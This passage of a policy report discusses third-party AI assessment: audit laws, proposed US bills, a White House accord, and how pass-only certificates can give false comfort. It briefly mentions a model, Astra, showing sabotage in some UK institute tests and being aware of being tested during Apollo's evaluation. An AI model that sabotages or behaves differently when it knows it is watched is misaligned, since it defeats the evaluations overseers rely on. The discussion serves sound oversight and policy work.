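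The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly designed assessment system could overlook the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Its companion overview, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds that experts still find it very hard to build tests that measure what they are meant to. Even an accredited, well-paid and fully independent evaluator could therefore run a bad test.

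*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), by the news site Transformer, reports that three proposals in the US Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None has become law.

The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would give developers a stronger incentive to produce clean reports. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, so developers would no longer choose their evaluators, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The UK institute's results for Astra ranged from no sabotage to frequent attacks, which suggests that even government evaluators would need freedom to try many kinds of test.

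The White House has also reached an accord with AI companies that involves independent assessments. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord contains a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, though Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules on who may do them.

Some critics believe evaluation regimes can do harm by giving false comfort. Suppose the insurer from the running example would normally attack its email assistant for two weeks before using it. At the pass rates used earlier, 45% of unsafe products would pass that test. If the insurer skips its own test because it sees an outside certificate based on only one week of attacks, 67% would pass. The certificate would make the insurer's customers less safe, even though the evaluator was independent and reported its test accurately.

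That argument is stronger against certificates that reduce a complicated test to a pass than against reports that state their limits. Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because its test was short and Astra was aware of being tested. The institute published the conditions that helped the attacker in its December tests, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their defences.
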